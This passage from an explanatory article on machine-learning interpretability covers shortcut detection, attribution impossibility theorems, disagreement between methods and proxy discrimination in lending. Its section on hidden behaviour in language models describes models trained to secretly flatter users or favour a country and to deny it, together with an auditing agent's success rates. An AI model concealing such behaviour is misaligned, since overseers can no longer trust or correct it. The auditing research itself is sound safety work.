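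They also did not measure the case between these two, in which an engineer doesn't suspect the tag but has tagged images among those she examines. The maps would then highlight the tag, and she might notice it. Her chances depend on how common the tag is. Ten randomly chosen images will include at least one tagged image 89% of the time if one image in five carries the tag, but only 18% of the time if one in fifty does.

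### Concept scores and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues also tried TCAV, which scores a model's response to human concepts. When they tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV detected the reliance without raising false alarms about normal models. It failed to detect reliance on the blur even when they tested for it. They then replaced the planted signals with legitimate concepts, six regions of the hand and wrist that radiologists examine. The scores of faulty and normal models did not differ significantly. This does not prove that the scores were the same, but TCAV did not clearly reveal a signal that nobody had named.

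A method called ACE is meant to find concepts without a person suggesting them. It cuts images into segments and treats the segments as concepts. The cutting step isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

The third kind of explanation ranked training images by their influence on a prediction. When a faulty model was given a tagged image, more of the top-ranked training images also had tags. An engineer could spot this pattern if she chose a tagged image to investigate and looked for tags in the results. Relying on a standard quality check instead would have misled her. It counts how many of the top-ranked images belong to the correct class, and faulty models scored higher on it than normal ones.

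### Two hundred people judge a model

Similarity indexes do not show what a person would make of the maps, so Adebayo and colleagues ran a study with 200 participants. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, but 52 had no familiarity with machine learning and another 47 had little, so this was not a study of professional engineers. Participants assessed a dog breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and left the other group unwarned. These are the median ratings:

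| Explanation shown | Normal model, unwarned | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, unwarned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Unwarned participants who saw explanations gave the faulty model a 3, while those who saw only its predictions gave it a 4. The difference was statistically significant for all three explanation methods. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, participants still gave the normal model a 4, so explanations did make people less sure of the faulty model in particular. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital whose reviewers feel neutral about a model could easily adopt it. Only warned participants who saw TCAV explanations rated the faulty model below 3.

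Small differences in this table are hard to interpret, because a one-point gap between medians can evidently arise for reasons other than insight into the model. People who received a warning but no explanation gave the faulty model a median rating one point higher than the normal one, which makes little sense as a judgment of quality.

### Shortcuts that explanations did expose

The best evidence that explanations can uncover an unsuspected bias comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up on unintended cues, and researchers use the name for models that rely on a spurious signal, or "shortcut". Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an older type of image classifier that recognised horses with excellent accuracy in PASCAL VOC 2007,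 a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output score backwards through the model and divides it among the pixels. For some horse photographs, most of the score was assigned to the lower left corner, where a line of text gave the source of the picture.

About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. The researchers say nobody had noticed the tags until heat maps highlighted them, and that people rarely look through such a large collection. They confirmed the finding by editing images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" output, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

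Heat maps did reveal an unknown signal here, but the conditions were favourable. The tag was legible, stayed in one corner, was common enough to turn up quickly, and had nothing to do with horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues were also comparing the classifier with a neural network whose heat maps for the same task highlighted the horse and rider, which made the bright corner look stranger. Because heat maps can highlight a tag that a model ignores, the researchers had to edit images to confirm that the classifier used it.

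The same paper describes a shortcut that people missed. The neural network needed square images, so the software filled in the borders of other shapes. In pictures of aeroplanes the filling was usually plain blue, like the sky, and the network learned to use it. The researchers looked through heat maps for all 20 classes of object without spotting this. They found it with a second tool, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps for a whole dataset into groups. It begins by measuring how alike every pair of maps is, for example with

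$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *h<sub>i</sub>* and *h<sub>j</sub>* are two maps and σ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. A clustering algorithm then looks for groups of maps that resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. For horses it found four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags in upright pictures, and tags in wide ones. A person still has to look at each group and decide whether it represents a sensible way of recognising a horse.

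In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used heat maps to examine models that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They had reason to suspect the models before they looked at any map. Many published models had learned from COVID-19 cases taken from one source and cases without COVID-19 taken from another. In their own version of such a dataset, 408 positive images came from journal figures and websites, while 112,120 negative images came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources would predict the disease perfectly. When they tested their models on images from other hospitals, the models lost half of their predictive performance.

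The maps helped explain the loss. They often highlighted the lungs, which would have reassured a casual reader. But they also highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on published images, and the edges of the picture. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and vice versa, and it often added or removed the same side markers. They also swapped the markers between images by hand, which shifted the diagnosis significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

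In this case, the way the data had been collected raised the suspicion, a test at new hospitals supported it, and explanations supplied the details. DeGrave and colleagues had expected a second dataset, with all images from one region of Spain, to contain fewer shortcuts. They learned otherwise through testing, when models trained on it also failed elsewhere. They still make a good argument for looking at explanations as well, which is that some shortcuts work in more than one place. Patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images in both of their datasets, so a model could exploit positioning and still do well at a new hospital.

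Investigators who can list likely shortcuts in advance don't need heat maps to check for them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes separate tests for properties such as sharpness and contrast in COVID-19 X-ray collections. Both properties differed with the diagnosis in COVIDx, a dataset that computer scientists assembled, but neither did in three datasets that medical professionals curated. Differences in sharpness resemble the blur that none of the heat maps revealed in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment. But a clean result from these tests rules out only the shortcuts on the list.

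### Traces that people cannot see

A heat map may contain traces of a shortcut that people fail to notice. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied to Adebayo and colleagues by replacing the human reader with a classifier. They trained 200 models on simple pictures of shapes, 100 with a planted signal and 100 without. They then used 70 models of each kind to train the classifier to tell from a model's explanations which kind it was, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each.

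The classifier did better than chance at identifying faulty models from heat maps, influential training examples and concept-based explanations. For one set of shapes, it often identified them from heat maps with 100% accuracy. It could do this even with images that lacked the signal and belonged to unrelated classes, where Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the maps that would have alerted a person. Since the classifier was tested on models that weren't used to train it, the differences in the explanations cannot just be random variation between training runs, at least for these simple pictures.

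This result makes the earlier paper's title look too sweeping as a claim about the explanations themselves, but it is less useful to an engineer. The classifier learned from dozens of models that its makers knew were faulty, all with the same kind of planted signal. An engineer who doesn't suspect a fault has no such set of models to learn from.

Some signals in images are also invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) discusses earlier research in which networks predicted patients' race from several types of medical scan, although human experts could see no sign of it. If a diagnostic model used that information, a heat map might highlight an ordinary-looking patch of tissue, and a radiologist would have no reason to object.

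### New tools for finding unknown shortcuts

Several recent methods are designed to find shortcuts that the user has not named. Researchers test most of them on shortcuts they already know about, because otherwise they could not count how many the method found. This is a fair way to measure success, but the person who tunes the method and reads its output usually knows which shortcuts to look for.

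In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used SpRAy to sort images by whether a model had relied on a shortcut. The shortcut matched the class in up to 98% of cases, and only eight training images in each of the smallest groups broke the pattern. For some datasets they obtained usable groups only after extensive tuning, and they doubt that someone unaware of the shortcut could have done the same. Gender was harder to isolate than a watermark, because a model can infer it from hair, make-up, chin shape and many other details. *Ensuring medical AI safety* likewise describes SpRAy, when applied to ordinary heat maps, as limited to biases that occupy a definite place in the image.

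Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, start from a model's mistakes. Their software breaks the network's internal activity into a small set of recurring patterns, or concepts. For each wrong answer, it works out what change in that activity would make the answer more nearly right. It flags a concept as a possible source of bias if these corrections tend to remove the concept when the model wrongly chose a class, and to add it when the model wrongly rejected that class. In Waterbirds, a standard test in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, the top-ranked concepts were reliably backgrounds.

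The method did less well with CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which hair colour is linked to gender. The suspected sources of bias it found were only weakly associated with gender, averaging 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The method can still reduce a bias that it does not clearly identify. Suppressing these suspected sources raised accuracy for the worst-served group by up to 10.4 percentage points, compared with up to 17.9 for Waterbirds.

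It needs correct labels, however, and a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Labels from past decisions are worse. If managers used to prefer men, a hiring model that copies their decisions makes no mistakes according to those labels, so there is no error to start from.

Other methods describe their findings in words. *S²COPE* (2026) examined 29,967 images of skin lesions, in which coloured calibration patches tend to appear beside harmless lesions. Without being given the names of any artefacts, it produced descriptions such as "orange circular marker", which a dermatologist would recognise as irrelevant. The researchers did, however, use patch labels to choose which images to filter out. After they retrained the classifier on the filtered data, inserting a patch still caused errors on 59.9% of the cancer images it had previously classified correctly, down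 from 74.9%. *UNBOX* (2026) needs only a model's output probabilities, but its search for shortcuts begins with a hint such as "a picture of a bird". *ConceptScope* (2025) searches the training data, so it can run before a classifier is trained, but a pattern it finds is only a candidate until someone checks that a model uses it.

In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) show what an investigator would have to read. They trained sound classifiers on clips in which, for example, applause always came with laughter. Tests without the extra sound confirmed that four of five classifiers had learned a shortcut. The software then cut out the moments that most influenced each classifier, had six audio-language models describe them, and kept the descriptions shared by at least three models.

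The software clearly named three of the four shortcuts: laughter for applause, a man's voice for cars and speech for liquids. It called the fourth, wind in recordings of birds, "Continuous Sound". It also listed "Sneezing" for a classifier that recognised dogs, apparently because the language models misidentified the sound of a small dog. Someone without the answers would have had to work out that "Laughter" revealed a real fault and "Sneezing" did not. But the software also pointed the researchers to a connection they had not planted. It listed "Crowd Noise" for a supposedly clean applause classifier, and when they checked, 21 of the 30 applause clips had labels for crowd sounds.

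*SPELUNKA* (2026) looks for unexpected associations, rather than planted faults, in models that link images with text. It found that a model associated smiling with the phrase "good person" in a collection of face photographs, and that one model retrieved pictures of Asian men and women disproportionately often in response to "person". An auditor might not think to test for biases like these. But the evidence comes largely from counting which images a model retrieves, so it is closer to broad direct testing than to an explanation of a decision.

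### Hidden behaviour in language models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether an investigator could identify a language model's hidden behaviour without being told what it was. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to admit it. The investigator, an AI agent, could talk to each model and use one additional tool, and then had ten guesses.

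The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings of text and collected the target model's continuations. Tools that examined the model's internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools. They helped with some models, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups. But two of the best-known techniques gave little benefit on any group, and one method of steering a model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%. Sometimes a tool found relevant evidence, but the agent couldn't separate it from noise or didn't turn it into the right guess.

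These behaviours came from narrow, deliberate training, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results on such models may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. The agent was also told in its instructions that there was something to find, an advantage that an engineer checking an ordinary model lacks.

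## Why can two models that behave differently get the same explanation?

Investigators in these experiments often failed because they did not know what to look for. Feature attributions can also be unhelpful when the question is precise. Suppose an applicant asks the invented lender whether opening one more credit account would improve her chances, and an engineer tries to answer from the SHAP value for her number of accounts. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that if the model is flexible enough, the engineer's answer may be no better than a random guess.

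### One attribution, opposite advice

Let the lender's model depend on a single feature, the number of credit accounts, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means ten. The output is now an approval score, so higher is better. The baseline is an applicant with no accounts, and the real applicant has five, which puts her at 0.5. Here are three models the lender might be using, with straight lines between the points shown:

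| Accounts | Position on scale | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Three | 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Five (applicant) | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Six | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| **Attribution for the applicant** | | **+0.40** | **+0.40** | **0** |

With only one feature, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both reduce to the applicant's score minus the baseline score. For an applicant with five accounts and a baseline of none, that is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 under both model A and model B. But model A's score is still rising at five accounts, so opening a sixth would raise her score. Model B's score peaked at three accounts and is falling at five, so she would raise her score by closing one. The attribution is accurate in both cases, but it measures the difference in score between five accounts and none, which does not determine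 how a sixth account would change the score.

In model C the score falls by 0.30 and then rises by 0.30, back to its starting value. Integrated Gradients adds these two changes, so the attribution is zero. The number of accounts still affects the score, since a sixth account would add 0.15.

### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues posted their result in 2022 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. It covers any attribution method with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if attributions add up whenever models do. For example, if a score is the sum of one curve for income and another for accounts, each feature receives the attribution that its own curve would receive alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients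 have both properties. For a model that is a sum of one-feature curves *f<sub>j</sub>*, they therefore give

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_j(X_j)\bigr]$$

where *x<sub>j</sub>* is the applicant's value and the second term is the curve's average over the baseline. A single baseline applicant counts as an average over one case.

The engineer has a yes-or-no question, such as whether a sixth account would raise the score. Let *h* be any rule for turning the list of attributions into an answer, including rules that involve tossing a coin. The rule's sensitivity is its probability of giving "yes" when the correct answer is yes, and its specificity is its probability of giving "no" when the correct answer is no. Both refer to the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem is

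$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}(h)$$

An engineer who ignored the attributions and answered "yes" at random 70% of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. That reaches the limit, so no way of interpreting the attributions can do better than guessing.

The proof constructs a pair of models like A and B for any question about the model's behaviour close to the applicant:

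1. Choose one pattern of behaviour near the applicant for which the correct answer is yes, and another for which it is no. Write each pattern as a sum of one-feature curves.
2. Each pattern fixes the curves only in a small range around her values. Everywhere else they are free. Raising a curve far from her raises its baseline average and so lowers her attribution, and lowering it does the opposite.
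3. Bend the free parts until every feature has the same attribution in both models. Their behaviour near the applicant has not changed.
4. The rule *h* now receives identical attributions for both models. If it gives "yes" with probability *p*, its sensitivity is at most *p* and its specificity at most 1 − *p*.

A longer list of features is no protection, because step 3 matches all of them.

### Where the theorem stops

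The proof applies only to models flexible enough to bend in this way, which includes neural networks but not linear models. If the engineer knew that the score was linear in the number of accounts, an attribution of 0.40 over five accounts would mean 0.08 per account, so a sixth would add another 0.08.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, but their explanations can still be misread. Suppose one column of data contains a useful signal mixed with measurement noise, and another column records only the noise. A good linear model subtracts the second column from the first, so it gives the noise column a nonzero weight even though that column has no statistical connection to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals among the methods that give importance to such columns. An analyst would be wrong to conclude from this that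 the noise column predicts which borrowers default, because the model uses it only to remove noise from the first column.

The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. The gradient does show how a model's output responds to tiny changes in an input. At five accounts, the slope is +0.08 per account for model A and −0.10 for model B, so it correctly distinguishes the two models. The slope may not be reliable for larger changes.

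The theorem also concerns the worst case. It guarantees that a misleading pair of models exists, but training might rarely produce one. A worst-case bound isn't enough to determine whether an engineer would do badly on average, because that depends on which models are likely.

### Later work: confirmation and repair

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), which its authors revised in November 2026, reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Imagine listing every model the lender might plausibly be using. The decision itself rules some out, because they would have scored this applicant differently. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows what the remaining models could do with a random sample of other applicants. Their results depend on how complicated the model is allowed to be:

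| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All smooth functions, even with a cap on steepness | Functions with a cap on steepness and on how fast the slope changes |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual with no guarantee of being the closest | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that is certainly the closest | (none of these classes) | Trees of any depth, continuous functions |

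The gradient row qualifies the exception described above. If a straight line has ripples too small to affect any score noticeably, its slope at one point depends on the ripples and does not show the line's overall direction. The last row is less encouraging than it looks, because practical counterfactual software searches for a close alternative but cannot guarantee that it finds the closest one.

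The proof for SHAP uses the fact that an applicant's attributions depend only on the model's average output and its output for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can therefore give everyone else different outputs without changing those attributions, provided its average output stays the same. The proof assumes that features vary continuously, so that exact matches have probability zero. It does not directly cover yes-or-no features such as a missed payment, because many applicants share the same value.

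Günther and colleagues show that collecting any finite number of explanations does not help either. Their standard is demanding, though, because a reader must be able to rule out a behaviour with certainty. They leave open whether many explanations could make some behaviour very unlikely. They also regard explanations as useful heuristics for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm, and recommend telling recipients how complicated the model is. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should use these methods until researchers have defined exactly what they measure. That objection is a fair defence of an engineer looking for ideas, but a much weaker one of a lender advising an applicant to open an account.

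Analysts often average the size of a feature's SHAP values over many people and drop features with a small average, which is not always safe. The average would catch model C, since an applicant with three accounts has an attribution of −0.30. But *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example of a model that depends on both of its features, although the SHAP value of one is zero for every point in the data. This is possible because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of values that never occur, and the model's outputs for those combinations can be chosen to cancel the feature's effect.

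They fix this by shuffling each column of the data independently before computing the SHAP values, so that the average includes those unreal combinations. They prove that a small average then does mean that dropping the feature has little effect, even with KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation, however rough its estimates are. The guarantee covers only whether a feature matters, so an applicant would still not learn which way to change it. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* instead changes the function *v(S)*, which sets the model's output when only some features are known, and derives corrected scores with their own guarantees.

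### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. This direct testing involves changing an input and measuring how the model's decision changes. The engineer can answer the applicant without an attribution by entering her application with six accounts instead of five. Model A returns 0.68 and model B returns 0.50.

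Lapuschkin and colleagues ran this kind of test when they edited a photograph of a Ferrari, as did DeGrave and colleagues when they swapped markers on X-rays. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the same reasoning to finding spurious features and to recourse (advice on how to get a different decision). The test also works on language models, where the edits are made to the prompt.

A single test covers a single applicant. For a question about many people, the engineer can draw applicants at random and count. Suppose she wants to know for what share of them a further account would raise the score. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of applicants *n* that is enough to estimate the share to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ:

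$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

At 95% confidence, 738 applicants are enough for a margin of five percentage points, and 18,445 are enough for a margin of one point. Each applicant requires two runs of the model, one before the change and one after. The formula doesn't depend on the model, so the same numbers apply to a short scorecard and a huge neural network. LIME runs the model thousands of times to explain one decision, so the number of runs is often comparable.

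The number of runs needed rises quickly as the question gets vaguer. Testing every combination of 20 yes-or-no features would take more than a million runs for each applicant, and a large model may need a lot of computing power for even one run. Some edits also create applications that no real customer would submit. Adding a sixth account may do this if the applicant's total borrowing and credit history stay the same, so the engineer has to decide which other details should change too.

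The logic of the impossibility results also applies to direct testing. If the model can be arbitrarily complicated, its score at six accounts proves nothing about its score at seven. But with direct testing, the engineer tests what she wants to know instead of inferring it from a number that measures something else. She still has to think of the question, and applicants usually can't ask it because they have no access to the model.

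### When two methods disagree about one decision

Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same decision by the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used explanations in their work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One described a refused loan for which bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another. This person would have trusted the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second, in effect judging by which explanation was plausible.

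Nearly all the interviewees thought comparing the raw numbers was pointless, because LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales. They cared whether methods agreed on the top features, their order and their direction. So Krishna and colleagues measured these kinds of agreement among six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

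The results varied greatly with the kind of data. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS criminal-risk records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods agreed better on which features were in the top five, but this measure overstates their agreement because COMPAS had only seven features here, so any two top-five lists must share at least three. On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when both worked with large patches of the image (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which work with single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

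Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP two-thirds of the time. That may reflect its reputation, since nothing on the screen showed which explanation was more faithful.

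*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) disputes that these conflicts are a fault, since the methods often compute different quantities and "it would be strange if they agreed". For Model B at five accounts, the gradient is negative and Integrated Gradients is positive. Both are right, because the gradient measures the effect of a small increase and Integrated Gradients measures the difference from having no accounts. The paper proposes that the analyst confirm that both methods explain the same output using the same features, compare their baselines and their treatment of missing features, and measure each method's approximation error against a more thorough run. The analyst should report a real disagreement only if all of that matches.

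This is a better way to read the figures, and it weakens any claim that low agreement proves one of the methods wrong. But it does little to help a person who receives a single explanation and isn't told which quantity it measures.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between explanation methods to interactions and correlations between features. To reduce it, the prescribed approach divides the data into regions where those effects are small, so that different methods give similar results within each region. Methods still conflict in ordinary use. In case studies that included German credit records, *XALIGN* (2026) found that LIME and two versions of SHAP sometimes disagreed on the direction or size of a feature's effect.

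LIME can explain the same decision differently each time it is run, because it draws a new random set of altered copies. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations before and after replacing a feature's exact values with a few broad ranges. Running LIME again changed its ranking of features more than this replacement did, but both changes were very small. Most of the instability was in the size of the attributions, so a user can rely more on which feature LIME ranks first than on the percentages.

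### Same predictions, different explanations

Models that behave alike can also receive different explanations, which is the reverse of the problem with models A and B. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studied models that made the same predictions and found that their SHAP attributions could differ depending on the type of model.

Retraining can have the same effect when features are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of income and debt-to-income ratio. These contain much of the same information, so a trained model may rely mainly on either one. Retraining with the same data and settings but a different random seed can produce an equally good model with their order of importance reversed. A lender that takes its reasons for refusal from the top of that ranking could then cite a different main reason, although nothing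 about the applicant has changed.

Caraker and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking based on a single model can simultaneously reflect that model, stay the same after retraining, and place every feature above or below every other. In their survey, 68% of 77 public datasets showed unstable rankings. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which reduces reversals to below 1% and reports interchangeable features as tied. This is sensible for a scientist asking which features matter in general. But a refused applicant was judged by one particular model, and the average partly describes at least 24 others that had no role in the decision.

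### Heat maps of a scrambled network

If a heat map describes what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, one layer after another from the output back to the input, and drew a new heat map at each stage.

Maps from the plain gradient changed substantially, as did those from GradCAM, which marks broad regions using the network's last image-processing layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation stayed the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Adebayo and colleagues got strikingly similar pictures from an edge detector, a simple program that involves no trained model. The Guided Backpropagation maps look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects. This is consistent with the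 earlier result in which Guided Backpropagation had the best score for highlighting the hospital tag but also gave the most false alarms about it, as one would expect from a method that picks out any crisp shape.

Integrated Gradients fell between these cases. Randomising just the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for and against the answer, but a bird in the photograph remained recognisable in the map as more layers were randomised. This happens because the formula multiplies each pixel's average slope by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero, so the outline of a bright object survives. A person looking at the map would see a bird and might conclude that the network had detected one.

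Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Even so, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, as if the shape of the digit had determined the answer.

The test has become a routine check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to its own new method. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the task, because a photograph with one central object gives any method little else to highlight. On images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right one and passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that randomising from the top changes some of the network's internal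 activity only mildly, so a good explanation should keep some resemblance to the original. A noisy method can score well just because its maps are erratic. Both papers' objections make a failed test less conclusive. Passing doesn't prove that a map is faithful either, since a map can depend on the weights and still misdescribe what they do.

In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained 90 networks, ten for each of nine diagnoses, on about 870,000 electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They then applied 12 attribution methods. The networks were very accurate, but methods from different families produced maps with little in common. Maps from the same method also varied between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, with average correlations of 0.41 to 0.65 for most methods.

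Arends and colleagues then randomised the weights of one network, which detected an irregular heartbeat. Most maps lost all resemblance to the originals, but those from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation kept some, even after every layer was random. SmoothGrad had also been the most consistent method across retrained networks, with a correlation of 0.82. Some of that consistency may therefore come from the shape of the heartbeat, which is the same whether or not a network has learned anything.

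## Does a low weight on race or sex show that a model is fair?

Suppose refused applicants accuse the invented lender of racial discrimination. The lender responds with SHAP values for thousands of decisions, and the value for race is zero in every one. Even if every explanation method gave the same result and retraining never changed it, the lender could still be approving one racial group far more often than another.

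### Zero weight, unequal results

Suppose the lender's model approves everyone who lives in one part of the city and refuses everyone else. Half of the applicants belong to racial group A and half to racial group B. The approved area is home to 80% of the applicants in group A and 20% of those in group B, so those are also the groups' approval rates. Yet the attribution to race is zero, because race is not an input, and every decision is attributed entirely to postcode.

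Postcode is a proxy here, a permitted feature that carries information about a protected one. In redlining, American lenders refused loans to whole neighbourhoods. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call this the classic case of an undesirable proxy in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*.

The explanation in this example is completely faithful to the model, which does not use race, but the applicants want to know whether the lender treats the two groups alike. Direct testing can miss the disparity too, because the decision stays the same when an engineer changes the race on an application and leaves the postcode alone. To find the disparity, she has to count the approvals in each group.

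### Two versions of SHAP

When features are correlated, the attribution to race also depends on which version of SHAP the analyst uses. SHAP fixes some features at the applicant's values and fills in the rest. The interventional version draws the rest from the whole population, ignoring any correlation with the fixed features, while the conditional version draws them only from people who share the fixed values.

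Suppose a model approves everyone who has feature 1, which is half of all applicants. Feature 2 is an exact copy of feature 1, but the model doesn't use it. For an approved applicant, the two versions work out like this:

| Features with a fixed value | Interventional: average approval | Conditional: average approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Feature 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Feature 2 | 50% | 100% |
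| Both | 100% | 100% |
| **Attribution to feature 1** | **50 points** | **25 points** |
| **Attribution to feature 2** | **0 points** | **25 points** |

In the conditional version, anyone who knows feature 2 also knows feature 1, so each feature gets 50 points if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, for an average of 25.

The same calculation gives race a share of the credit in the postcode example. Knowing only that an applicant belongs to group A raises the expected approval rate from 50% to 80%. Race therefore contributes 30 points if it is added before postcode and nothing if it is added after, an average of 15. For an approved applicant from group A, the other 35 points go to postcode. Everyone in group B gets −15 points for race. The conditional version does reflect the connection with race, but 15 points still looks small beside 35, and the 30-point difference between the two groups'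 race attributions is only half the real gap in approvals.

The analyst also chooses which columns to include in the explanation. In the first loan example, income received 25 points and the missed payment 35. Suppose the lender's data also contain an exact copy of the missed-payment column, and the analyst includes it. If the four scores from that example serve as the conditional averages, the formula now gives 30 points to income, 15 to the missed payment and 15 to the copy. In the explanation, income is now the main reason for the refusal, although the model's decisions are the same.

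Kumar and colleagues apply this to discrimination. If the original column is a protected feature and the copy is a permitted one, a fairness audit that includes both columns will produce different numbers from an audit of the same model that includes only the original. An auditor could therefore make the protected feature look less important by including the copy.

### Which version suits a question about discrimination?

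Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each version has a use. The interventional version is "true to the model" because it gives credit only to features that the model uses. To test its value to borrowers, they trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average value. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking, because the conditional ranking led them to change some features that had little effect on the model.

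The conditional version is "true to the data", and it can give credit to a feature the model never receives. Chen and colleagues showed this with a model that predicts death within five years, using health survey data on 25,535 people. They left body mass index out of the model, but the conditional version still gave it importance because it is correlated with features the model used. They suggest this could reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its makers had excluded. They also note that checking which inputs are correlated with the sensitive feature is a simpler way to look for proxies.

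Other researchers think it is a mistake to give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) discusses a case similar to the copied feature and calls the conditional result misleading. This objection is fair if the goal is to describe how the model computes its output, but someone investigating indirect discrimination is looking for this kind of dependence.

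The interventional version is therefore suited to testing whether a model uses race directly, while the conditional version comes closer to testing whether its decisions depend on race indirectly. Neither replaces a comparison of approval rates. The conditional version also needs a record of each applicant's race and a reliable model of how all the features are related. Kumar and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP's definition is conditional, but the software assumes features are independent and so calculates something close to the interventional version. A lender that reports a zero for race from KernelSHAP has probably shown only that its model does not use race directly.

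### Do people notice a proxy?

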